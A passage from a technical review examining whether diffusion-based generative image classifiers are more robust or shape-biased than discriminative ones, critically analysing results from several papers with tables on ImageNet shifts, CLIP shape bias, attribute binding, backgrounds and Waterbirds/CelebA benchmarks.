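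Given that conclusion, some of the ResNet-50's rise from 0.56 to 0.68 above may come from having more images, which makes a better classifier in general, and some from having more varied ones. The model-vs-human benchmark doesn't correct for ordinary accuracy, so its scores can't separate the two effects. Varied images also aren't enough by themselves, since CLIP's ResNet-50 version did poorly on the benchmark despite its web data.

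Varied data could help because the training set contains pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, or because variety teaches a model features that work on images unlike any it has seen. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the first explanation by removing every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are, then training CLIP models on the rest. The models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than models trained on ImageNet with the same standard accuracy, so close resemblance to the test images can't fully explain CLIP's robustness.

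However, CLIP may still be familiar with the test styles after this pruning. The pruning only removes individual images that closely resemble test images, so a drawing of a bicycle can stay in the training set if it isn't close to any test sketch, and the model can still learn from it what drawings look like. Removing every sketch and painting would be a stricter test of whether CLIP can recognise styles it has never seen.

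*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) discusses the findings of Fang and colleagues but still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Those experiments compared contrastive training with ordinary classification and included no generative classifier. They make data the obvious candidate explanation for the robustness of Stable Diffusion and Imagen, but they don't show that a generative objective adds nothing on the same images.

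### Diffusion classifiers that saw only ImageNet

DiT-XL/2, the version of DiT that Li and colleagues tested, removes this confound because it was trained only on ImageNet, like the ResNets and vision transformers it was compared with. It was also at a small disadvantage, because mirroring was the only augmentation used on its training images, while classifiers usually also benefit from random cropping and stronger augmentations.

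On ImageNetV2, DiT's accuracy drops 12.8 points, close to the usual 12-point drop for ordinary ImageNet models and about twice CLIP's drop. On ObjectNet, Li and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Kind | Training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | generative | web | 58.9 | 38.3 |
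| CLIP ResNet-50 | discriminative | web | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| DiT | generative | ImageNet | 77.3 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50 | discriminative | ImageNet | 77.6 | 35.6 |

Within each pair, the two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, and the generative one is slightly worse on ObjectNet. The web-trained pair loses about 20 points on ObjectNet, while the ImageNet-trained pair loses more than 40. On this dataset, robustness varies with the training data and has no visible connection to modeling $p(x \mid y)$.

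Comparisons within each pair are more trustworthy than the comparison between pairs. DiT and the ordinary ResNet-50 chose among classes they had trained on, while the web-trained classifiers had only prompts. That difference alone could affect the results. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell steadily as researchers trained models further on the target dataset. The list of candidate classes may also have differed between the pairs. Li and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion and CLIP have different architectures and training sets, so even that pair isn't closely matched.

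DiT's only clear win in the study is on ImageNet-A, where it beats the best baseline, a ViT-B/16, by 10 points. With 5,000 test images, the margin of error is about one point. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which explains why ResNets score near zero, but it's less obvious why this selection would lower the scores of vision transformers.

Vision transformers probably also tend to misclassify the images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, though to a lesser extent. Geirhos and colleagues found that the error consistency between a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 across five datasets. If DiT's errors agree less with a ResNet-50's, selecting images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong would give DiT an easier test than the vision transformers had. Measuring the error consistency between DiT and a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs would show how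 much of the 10-point lead this could explain.

### Snow and cartoons

CNS-Bench gives nearly the opposite result. Dünkel and colleagues built the benchmark by generating pictures of ImageNet objects with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and gradually changing their style or weather. They trained a small add-on to the generator's weights for each class and type of change, then increased its strength in steps, so a scene can go from light snow to a blizzard while its layout stays roughly the same. An automatic filter removed most pictures that no longer showed the right object, and the researchers estimate from a user study that about 1% of the remaining pictures have this problem.

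The full benchmark has 14 types of change and about 192,000 images, but DiT was too slow to run on all of it. It was tested on about 12,000 images with two types of change, snow and cartoon style. These images covered 100 classes at four strengths, with at most 20 images per combination. On average, DiT lost 10.6 points of accuracy compared with the unchanged images. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training lost 7, and one first trained to fill in missing patches, as a masked autoencoder (MAE), lost 5. DiT fell further behind as the changes became stronger. All three models were trained only on ImageNet.

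The same scenes appear at several strengths, so the 12,000 images carry less information than 12,000 images of different scenes would. Still, a gap of more than 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The supervised vision transformer was not a particularly strong baseline, since it was the least robust of the five architectures the researchers compared on the full benchmark.

The bigger limitation is that snow and cartoons are only two of the 14 changes. Dünkel and colleagues show that the ranking of ordinary classifiers varies from one change to another, and DiT's rank might vary too.

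All the pictures are also synthetic, which may matter more for a diffusion classifier than for the others. Jeong and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers do much worse on pictures from other generators than on pictures from their own diffusion model. Measuring the drop relative to unchanged generated pictures removes some of this problem, but not all of it if strong changes make the pictures look more artificial.

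Dünkel and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers sometimes fail abruptly on the cartoon images because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class. DiT could be especially prone to this error, since it chooses the class that best accounts for the whole picture, and "comic book" accounts for the drawing style as well as the content. This explanation applies only if DiT chose among all 1,000 classes, as the ordinary classifiers did, and it can't explain any failures in snow.

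### Can both results be right?

The results from ImageNet-A and CNS-Bench are compatible, because Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for DiT only on ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet, DiT's accuracy was 45.0 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet, a larger drop than six of the seven discriminative models in the study had. This agrees with the CNS-Bench result. ObjectNet consists of real photographs, so the synthetic images in CNS-Bench can't be the only reason DiT did poorly on that benchmark.

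DiT beat six of the seven discriminative models on ImageNet-Sketch in Chen and colleagues' tests, so it is not generally fragile. It seems to do well on some kinds of change and badly on others, with no overall advantage that would justify calling diffusion classifiers more robust. Li and colleagues disagree with Dünkel and colleagues mostly about how far to generalise from one or two datasets.

Like DiT, MAE learns by restoring damaged images, but it is then trained with labels as a discriminative classifier. It lost half as much accuracy as DiT. Learning to restore images may therefore help prepare a model for classification, even if choosing the class with the lowest restoration error is not the best way to use what the model has learned.

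CNS-Bench also gives some evidence that robustness doesn't come only from more data. Dünkel and colleagues compared vision transformers of one size using relative corruption error, which divides the accuracy a model loses by the accuracy that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, loses on the same images. Lower is better. Ordinary training on ImageNet gave 0.926, and adding the much larger ImageNet-21K lowered this to 0.722. Three methods that first learned from ImageNet without labels gave between 0.636 and 0.732. On these images, changing how the model learned from ImageNet helped about as much as adding many more photographs. Fang and colleagues, however, found that such methods add little effective robustness. The two studies used different test images and different measures, and only Fang and colleagues corrected for ordinary accuracy.

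### The missing shape bias score

Li and colleagues and Dünkel and colleagues tested DiT for accuracy, not for shape bias. Jaini and colleagues did compare shape bias, but their diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, were both trained on web data. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether a diffusion classifier needs web images to have a shape bias. The hybrid energy-based models described earlier reached nearly 70% shape bias without web-scale captions, but they are not diffusion classifiers.

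The test would take a manageable amount of compute. The 16 categories of the model-vs-human benchmark correspond to 227 ImageNet classes, so testing DiT on all 1,280 cue-conflict images would mean scoring about 290,000 image-class pairs, whereas Dünkel and colleagues had to score at least 1.2 million for CNS-Bench. A shape bias above 90% would mean that Imagen's preference for shape doesn't require web data. A shape bias near the ResNet-50's 21% would suggest that Imagen's preference comes from its data, text encoder or small input images, and would be strong evidence against generative modeling as the main cause.

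## How much do the architecture and the text encoder matter?

The architecture of the image network can shift shape bias by tens of points. One version of CLIP has a shape bias of about 21% and another about 60%, although OpenAI trained both on captioned web images with the same objective. But architecture is not a good explanation for Imagen's 99% shape bias, because the three image generators that Jaini and colleagues tested have different architectures and text encoders, and all score above 90%.

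The text encoder's effect is harder to isolate. The most direct attempt compares a diffusion classifier with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder, but the numerical evidence for its conclusions about attributes and backgrounds is weaker than presented.

### CLIP as a natural experiment

CLIP's image encoder is a ResNet in some versions and a vision transformer in others. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured the shape bias of several CLIP versions and some networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives percentages. The last two columns, derived from their figures, show the share of all cue-conflict images that each network named by shape and by texture.

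| Image network | Training | Shape bias | Named by shape | Named by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22 | 15 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 21 | 15 | 58 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 29 | 19 | 47 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 25 | 18 | 53 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 45 | 29 | 35 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP | 60 | 51 | 33 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | CLIP | 61 | 52 | 34 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | CLIP, then ImageNet | 32 | 27 | 56 |

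CLIP's ResNet-50 has about the same shape bias as a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training, so captions and web-scale data are not enough to make a network rely on shape over texture. CLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies more than three times as many images by shape as CLIP's ResNet-50 does, so the ViT's higher shape bias comes from more shape answers, not just fewer texture answers.

Architecture alone doesn't determine shape bias either. Further training on ImageNet cut the shape bias of one CLIP transformer from 61% to 32%, although the network still named either the shape or the texture in 83% of the images. A vision transformer can apparently develop a strong preference for shape, depending on its training.

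ViT-L/14 is also a much bigger network than ResNet-50, and size could account for part of the 40-point gap. But the larger ResNets in the table score only 4 to 7 points higher than the ResNet-50s, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain most of it. Measuring the shape bias of OpenAI's larger ResNet versions of CLIP, some of which are many times the size of the ResNet-50, would be an easy way to check. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak) tests the effect of parameter count separately for generative classifiers.

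Attention alone, the operation that distinguishes transformers from convolutional networks, doesn't seem to be the cause. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested a ResNet-50 in which attention replaced every convolution. The modified network's shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Each position in the modified network could attend only to a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, whereas a vision transformer can connect any two parts of the image from its first layer. This longer reach may be the cause, though the ViT-B/16 in the table had also seen more training images than the ImageNet ResNets.

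### Architecture, objective and augmentation

Shape bias also varies among convolutional networks. Hermann and colleagues measured 11% for VGG16, 20% for ResNet-50, 23% for Inception-ResNet v2 and 28% for AlexNet. Across 16 networks with high ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Designing a network to resemble the primate visual system made no consistent difference, as three such networks scored 15%, 20% and 37%.

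One experiment compared the effect of architecture with that of the training objective by taking networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, freezing their convolutional layers and retraining their final layers with labels. The values in the table are percentages.

| Objective | AlexNet shape bias | ResNet-50 shape bias | ResNet-50 ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the class | 29.8 | 21.9 | 75.8 |
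| Predict how far the image was rotated | 47.0 | 32.3 | 44.4 |
| Match altered copies of an image (Exemplar) | 29.9 | 14.4 | 41.8 |
| Match altered copies of an image (SimCLR) | – | 37.0 | 69.2 |
| Learn alongside an image generator (BigBiGAN) | – | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| Predict the class, with SimCLR's alterations | – | 40.4 | 76.3 |

AlexNet has a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 under all three objectives used to train both. The objective affects shape bias about as much as the architecture does, and the two effects seem largely independent.

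The BigBiGAN row is the most relevant to diffusion classifiers. BigBiGAN trains a generator and an image encoder (here a ResNet-50) together, without labels. The encoder's shape bias is 10 points higher than that of the network trained to predict classes. But predicting rotations, which involves no image generation, raised shape bias by the same amount, and ordinary classification with SimCLR's alterations raised it by more, so generative training gave this network no particular advantage. The comparison is limited because the final classifier was discriminative and BigBiGAN does not train on noisy images.

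The largest effect came from changing the training images. Hermann and colleagues added one change after another to an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested each network on the standard cue-conflict images:

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Named by shape | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 76.8 |
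| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 73.5 |
| The alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 72.0 |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2 | 38.3 | 71.1 |

The same architecture's shape bias rose from 20% to 62%, more than the difference between CLIP's two image networks. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but most of that gain came with colour distortion alone, when shape bias was only 26%.

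Cropping is another difference between diffusion classifiers and ordinary ones. A standard ResNet-50 trains on random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a small crop often cuts off the object's outline and leaves its texture. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 6 points. DiT's only augmentation was mirroring, so its training images always showed objects more or less whole. If DiT has a higher shape bias than a standard ResNet-50, up to about 9 points of the difference could be due to cropping.

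### What a denoising network could add

Most diffusion models use either a U-Net or a diffusion transformer (DiT). A U-Net shrinks its input in stages, then enlarges it again, and directly connects stages of the same resolution so that fine detail can bypass the low-resolution middle. The U-Nets in Imagen and Stable Diffusion combine convolutions with attention. A DiT divides the image into patches and processes them much as a vision transformer does.

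| Model | Image network | What it works on | Source of the text or class input | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | U-Net | pixels | T5, a language model | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | autoencoder's code | CLIP's text encoder | 93% |
| Parti | transformer | tokens | its own text encoder | 92% |
| DiT | transformer | autoencoder's code | class label, no text encoder | – |

Among the generators, convolution-heavy networks have at least as high a shape bias as the transformer, the opposite of the pattern in CLIP. Imagen has a high shape bias without an autoencoder, so an autoencoder isn't necessary, though the way Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses textures might contribute to its 93% shape bias.

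A ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions before predicting a class, which discards information about where each feature was. Neither kind of denoising network can discard positions in this way, because it has to produce a whole image.

Hermann and colleagues have some evidence that the averaging step matters. They trained simple classifiers to identify the shape and texture of cue-conflict images from the activations of a frozen ResNet-50. Just before the averaging step, these classifiers identified the shape in 66% of images and the texture in 81%. Accuracy on shape was lower after it. In AlexNet, classifiers trained on the convolutional layers were more accurate on shape (78%) than on texture (66%), even though the complete network is biased toward texture. Much of the texture bias therefore arises late in the network, in layers that a denoiser doesn't have.

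A good test of the architecture's effect would be to train the diffusion model's own network as a discriminative classifier. For example, one could replace the output layer of DiT's transformer with one that predicts the class, then train the network on the same noisy images. Huang and colleagues' experiment with a linear layer on a frozen diffusion model comes fairly close, but it measured resistance to attacks rather than shape bias. It also can't show how the architecture would behave if trained discriminatively from the start, because the denoiser had already learned its features by restoring images.

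### The text encoder and the wording of prompts

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, which learned from images and captions together, while Imagen uses T5, which learned from text alone. Stable Diffusion has a shape bias of 93%, but CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image encoder scores about 60%, so the text encoder does not explain why Stable Diffusion relies on shape more than CLIP does. It could account for some of the 6-point difference in shape bias between Stable Diffusion and Imagen, but those models also differ in resolution and in whether they work on pixels.

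Prompt wording appears to have a much larger effect in Jaini and colleagues' results. The 80 prompts lowered CLIP's shape bias from 80% to 57% and raised its OOD accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71, a gain about as large as Imagen's lead over a ResNet-50. One likely reason is that the prompts describe drawings, sculptures and toys as well as photographs, and many of the benchmark's images don't look like photographs.

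Gavrikov and colleagues found almost no such effect on shape bias. ViT-L/14 scored 60.2% both with the class name alone and with "a photo of a" in front of it, and 61.0% with 80 prompts. Across all the CLIP-like models they tested, the largest difference between prompts was about 3 points.

The two studies may not have tested the same network. Jaini and colleagues describe their CLIP model as ViT-L/14, the largest version, but their detailed results label both CLIP entries as the smaller ViT-B. Clark and Jaini used ViT-L/14 with one prompt and found that it named 51.6% of cue-conflict images by shape, and Gavrikov and colleagues' figures imply 50.7%. The drop from 80% to 57% may therefore apply only to the smaller network, or to one prompt. If so, Stable Diffusion's lead over the largest CLIP is about 32 points whichever prompt CLIP uses, and a single prompt is also less likely to have given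 OpenCLIP a much higher shape bias before Wolff and colleagues blurred its images.

There is little evidence on how prompts affect generators. Clark and Jaini tried four prompts with diffusion classifiers on CIFAR-100 and got accuracies within 1.5 points of one another, but shape bias can change even when ordinary accuracy stays stable. The 80 prompts written for CLIP lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the captioning model CapPa, so they don't help every model.

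Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a large language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Eight of these models use the same CLIP image encoder but differ in the language model and how it receives the image. Their shape biases range from 4 points below the encoder's own to 4 points above it, which suggests that the language model usually has a small effect.

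Explicit instructions have a larger effect. InternVL-Chat 1.1 has a shape bias of 68% when asked a neutral question. Gavrikov and colleagues used another language model to search for instructions that would shift this bias, and moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in how often the model named one of the two cues. The search used the test images, so these are optimistic estimates of how far a prompt can shift the bias. Instructions also affect people, whose shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues asked them to identify the texture and ignore the shape.

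Changing the image had a stronger effect than changing the words. Adding noise to the test images raised the shape bias of another vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, from 59% to as much as 90%, but reduced its accuracy somewhat. Shuffling small patches of the image lowered its shape bias to 8%. The steering results don't transfer directly to CLIP and diffusion classifiers, because these don't follow instructions, but the results show that the same network's shape bias can differ considerably depending on the question.

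### Matching attributes to objects

A text encoder could also affect whether a classifier matches attributes to the right objects. Clark and Jaini found that diffusion models could do this in some artificial scenes where CLIP failed, but Imagen had the advantage of the T5 text encoder. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* removes that difference by comparing Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which has the same text encoder.

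The test pictures show two objects, such as a strawberry and a banana, and the prompts have the form "a red strawberry and another object". A classifier makes a swap error if it gives the strawberry the banana's colour. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $s$ the share of swap errors, the paper's measure of bias is

$$\mathrm{CAB} = \frac{s - c + 1}{2}$$

where CAB stands for concept association bias and lower is better. The diffusion classifier has a lower CAB in all seven categories. The table shows the correct answers and swap errors behind those scores, in percent.

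| Attribute | OpenCLIP: correct | OpenCLIP: swapped | Diffusion: correct | Diffusion: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 11.2 | 86.7 | 21.2 | 64.0 |
| Unnatural colour | 61.9 | 36.1 | 61.5 | 33.9 |
| Characteristic part | 9.5 | 60.2 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| Material or texture | 25.9 | 44.5 | 7.9 | 15.6 |
| Shape | 38.2 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| Size | 33.8 | 66.2 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| Temperature | 25.8 | 74.2 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

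The paper claims that the diffusion classifier also got more answers right in every category, and concludes that its lower CAB isn't due to weak recognition. The table contradicts this claim for material and texture, where the diffusion classifier was right 7.9% of the time and OpenCLIP 25.9%. The diffusion classifier's CAB is lower in this category only because it usually chose neither object's material. CAB has the same flaw as shape bias, since a classifier can improve its score by giving more answers that match neither cue. The diffusion classifier was also much worse at naming the material of a single object (37% against 64%), so weak recognition is a good explanation for its lower CAB here.

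The noise level may have contributed. For the attribute tests, the researchers used only timesteps 800 to 999 out of 1,000, where very little of an object's surface is left. That choice follows Jeong and colleagues, who found that it improves accuracy on attributes, but it is a poor setting for telling wood from ceramic.

Two more categories are nearly tied. OpenCLIP leads by 0.4 points on unnatural colours, and the 1.7-point difference on characteristic parts could easily be due to chance with 600 images.

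For shape, size and temperature, the percentages of correct and swapped answers add up to 100%, apart from rounding, which suggests that the classifiers had only two options and that guessing would give 50%. The diffusion classifier scored 55%, 53% and 49%, so it barely used the arrangement of the attributes. OpenCLIP scored below 50% because it tended to choose the other object's attribute. The diffusion classifier's advantage over OpenCLIP in these categories therefore doesn't show that it matches attributes to objects well.

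Even on natural colour, the clearest success, the diffusion classifier chose the wrong object's colour three times as often as the right one. In a further experiment, with a picture of an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, the prompt "a purple carrot" directed the part of the network that handles the word "carrot" towards the eggplant. This suggests that the errors occur because the network locates the colour first and gives too little weight to which object has it.

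The prompt's wording matters here too. Across 12 versions tested on a subset of the natural colours, the diffusion classifier's CAB ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. This spread of 0.21 is larger than the classifier's 0.16 advantage over OpenCLIP with the chosen prompt. The comparison would be more convincing if OpenCLIP had been tested with the same 12 versions.

### Dependence on backgrounds

The background test uses ImageNet-B, a set of photographs in which an image generator has replaced the background but not the object. Some new backgrounds fit the object, while others conflict with it in colour or texture. The researchers also cut out the objects to make a version with no background. They used 20 classes and 525 images per condition. Accuracies are in percent.

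| Background | OpenCLIP | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5 | 91.4 |
| Generated from the class name | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| Generated from a caption of the image | 94.5 | 85.0 |
| Conflicting colour | 92.0 | 76.8 |
| Conflicting texture | 90.1 | 72.4 |
| None | 97.1 | 81.3 |

The diffusion classifier loses 15 points of accuracy with conflicting colours and 19 with conflicting textures. OpenCLIP loses less than half as many, 5.5 and 7.4 points, based on the accuracies reported in the paper, although the paper's summary gives its loss as about 2 points.

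However, OpenCLIP starts much closer to 100%, and losing the same number of percentage points doesn't mean the same thing at different starting accuracies. Another way to compare the models is by their ratio of right to wrong answers. With conflicting textures, this ratio falls from 39 to 9 for OpenCLIP and from 10.7 to 2.6 for the diffusion classifier, a factor of about four for both. With conflicting colours, both ratios fall by a factor of a little over three. On this scale, the two models are about equally sensitive to a misleading background. Effective robustness would be a better measure, but calculating it requires results from many ordinary classifiers on the same images.

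Removing the background gives stronger evidence. OpenCLIP's accuracy barely changes, while the diffusion classifier loses 10 points and its ratio of right to wrong answers falls by more than half, so the diffusion classifier does seem to need the background more. Part of the loss could come from how unusual a cut-out object looks, since diffusion classifiers do badly on images unlike those they generate.

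A plausible reason for this dependence is that the classifier adds up the denoising error over the whole image, so a large background can contribute more than a small object. The error is greater in the background than on the object at every noise level, which supports this explanation. But only differences in error between prompts affect the decision, so a better test would measure those differences separately for the object and the background.

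The same rule could explain a weakness with small objects. In another test, the classifiers chose between two captions that differed in one object. When the wrong caption changed the largest object, which the correct caption named first, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 95%. When the wrong caption changed a smaller object and the largest came last, its accuracy was only 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77%. An analysis of the errors suggests that object size matters more than word order.

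### What a shared text encoder leaves uncontrolled

The researchers say that sharing the text encoder isolates the effect of the classification method, but the two models still differ in other ways. Stable Diffusion has a U-Net and an autoencoder, while OpenCLIP has a vision transformer. They also differ in training procedure, input resolution and whether noise is added to their inputs. They even use the text encoder differently. OpenCLIP compresses a whole caption into one vector and compares it with one vector for the image, while Stable Diffusion's network can attend to individual words. OpenCLIP may also have an advantage because its text encoder was trained together with its image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion reuses the already trained text encoder.

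To see whether the biases depend on the U-Net, the researchers repeated some of the tests with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer. Conflicting textures lowered its accuracy from 42% to 27%, and its accuracy on the captions fell from 76% to 48% when the changed object was small. Both drops are in the same direction as before, so the weaknesses are probably not peculiar to U-Nets. But Stable Diffusion 3 was a much poorer classifier to begin with, and its training data and text processing also differ. The researchers accept that the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, and they leave an experiment that changes only the network to future work.

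## Does the advantage survive training from scratch on the same data?

Part of the advantage survives. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generative and discriminative classifiers from random weights on the same five datasets, so neither kind had web-scale data or a pretrained text encoder. The generative classifiers did better on the shifted test data for all five. But their lead over the best discriminative baseline was large on only two datasets, and on both the generative model was about fifteen times the size of a ResNet-50. A later study of text classifiers found the opposite result on one of the five datasets.

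### The five benchmarks

Each dataset contains cues that work in training and fail on some of the test data:

- **Waterbirds** shows waterbirds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land, mostly on the matching background.
- **CelebA** asks whether a person is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so gender is a shortcut.
- **Camelyon** contains microscope images of tissue. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth.
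- **FMoW** contains satellite images, with test images from a different period and several world regions.
- **CivilComments** asks whether an online comment is toxic, which in the training data is correlated with the demographic groups it mentions.

For images, the generative classifier was a diffusion model with a U-Net that works on a compressed version of each image, as in Stable Diffusion, and the discriminative classifiers were ResNets. For text, the generative classifier was a language model that receives the label and then predicts the comment word by word, and the discriminative classifier was a transformer encoder.

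The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy, or accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. For FMoW, that subgroup is the worst region in the later images. Camelyon is the exception, where "shifted" means accuracy on the fourth hospital. The middle columns show the best of four discriminative methods by shifted accuracy, which slightly favours the baselines.

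| Dataset | Standard: ordinary | Standard: shifted | Best discriminative: ordinary | Best discriminative: shifted | Generative: ordinary | Generative: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 88.1 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 94.1 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 52.1 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
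| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 90.1 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers beat standard training by 47 points on Waterbirds, 19 on CelebA, 12.5 on Camelyon and about 8 on each of the other two. Tuning doesn't explain these gains, because Li, Kumar and Pathak tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each of three sizes of ResNet but used default settings for the diffusion models. They also selected every model by its accuracy on ordinary validation data, so the shifted test data couldn't influence the selection.

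Class balance explains much of the gain on CelebA and CivilComments. In both datasets, one class is much rarer than the other, and the hardest groups (blond men, and toxic comments about particular demographic groups) belong to the rare class. A network with standard training predicts the rare class only when the evidence for it is strong. The best baseline on these two datasets corrects this by drawing the same number of training examples from each class. On CelebA it comes within half a point of the generative classifier, a difference of about one photograph among the 180 blond men in the standard test set.

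The generative classifiers get a similar correction from their decision rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak describe them as choosing the class with the lowest loss, which leaves out $p(y)$ and so treats the classes as equally common. The class-balanced baseline is therefore the fairer comparison, and against it the gains shrink to 0.5 points on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. This baseline also has higher ordinary accuracy, by 3 points on CelebA and 10 on CivilComments.

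This also affects the claim of effective robustness. Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted accuracy on shifted data against ordinary accuracy for many training runs, and called the generative approach the first algorithmic change to rise above the usual line. It clearly did so only on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets where class balance matters most. It may also have done so on Camelyon, but the results there are noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lie on the same line as the discriminative ones. The 47-point gain on Waterbirds is a real advantage, but it isn't effective robustness, because it is what one would expect from a classifier with much better ordinary accuracy.

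Two other tests, Living-17 and Entity-30, don't involve human faces or demographic groups. Their classes are broad categories, and the test images show subtypes that were missing from the training images. Diffusion classifiers again scored above the line, well above it on Entity-30 and slightly above it on Living-17. The discriminative results came from an earlier paper rather than new training runs, so differences in training procedure could explain some of the gap.

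### What still differs on images

The diffusion model's U-Net has 395 million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained ResNet-101s and ResNet-152s to test whether size explains the results. The larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon. On FMoW, ResNet-101 improved on ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 brought no further gain. They conclude that size does not explain the results.

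That is too confident, because a ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the U-Net. The test also shows only that ResNets make poor use of extra parameters on these datasets. Among the generative classifiers, a larger model was significantly better on FMoW, in both ordinary and shifted accuracy. On Camelyon, a smaller model did better on the fourth hospital than one 5.5 times as large, so size can't explain the lead there. Testing a diffusion model of about 26 million parameters on Waterbirds would be more informative than testing a bigger ResNet.

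A second difference is that the autoencoder had already been trained on other images, so the image models didn't start entirely from scratch. In their appendix, Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with principal component analysis (PCA), fitted separately to each dataset. PCA finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among 8 × 8 patches, and they kept the top four.

| Encoding | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: worst group | Camelyon: fourth hospital |
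|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained autoencoder | 96.8 | 79.4 | 69.4 | 90.8 |
| PCA | 93.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 93.8 |
| Standard ResNet | 88.8 | 32.2 | 50.5 | 78.3 |

They conclude that pretraining has no consistent effect, since PCA did better on two of the three datasets. That is fair on average, but on Waterbirds the pretrained autoencoder accounts for 18 points of the 47-point gain. The other 29 points and the whole gain on Camelyon remain without any outside data.

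However, PCA introduces its own confound. It reduces the 192 colour values of each patch to four numbers. In photographs, the patterns that vary most are coarse, such as overall brightness or a gradual change from one side to the other, so keeping only those patterns acts roughly as a low-pass filter. The ResNets received images with their fine detail intact. Differences between hospitals in staining and scanning may be partly visible in that detail, which could be one reason the PCA version did best on Camelyon. Training a ResNet-50 on images rebuilt from the PCA codes would be an easy way to test this.

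Unlike the diffusion model, the ResNets were apparently trained without added noise, using only mirroring and random crops. Training with noise can by itself raise an ordinary ResNet's shape bias considerably, though it did little for its accuracy on distorted images. Random crops may have hurt the ResNets on Waterbirds in particular, because a small crop can miss the bird and show only water under the label "waterbird", which teaches the shortcut that the test penalises. The diffusion classifier also had the advantage of averaging across 100 noise samples per class at test time.

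On CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs did better than one trained from scratch, but it still had less effective robustness than the generative classifier. There was no such test on Waterbirds, where the gap is much larger and ImageNet's many bird photographs might help more.

The Waterbirds result is compatible with the finding that Stable Diffusion loses more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the background disappears, because the two comparisons use different baselines. The ResNet was trained only on Waterbirds and gets two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while OpenCLIP's training images show objects on all kinds of backgrounds. A diffusion classifier can depend less on the background than the ResNet and more than OpenCLIP.

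### The matched text comparison

The cleanest control in the study is on CivilComments, because moving the label is enough to make a language model either a generative or a discriminative classifier. The model learns $p(x \mid y)$ if the label comes before the comment, and can learn $p(y \mid x)$ if the label comes after it, with or without also learning to predict the comment's words. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all three versions with the same architecture and number of parameters. Accuracies are in percent.

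| What the model learns | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7 | 35.4 |
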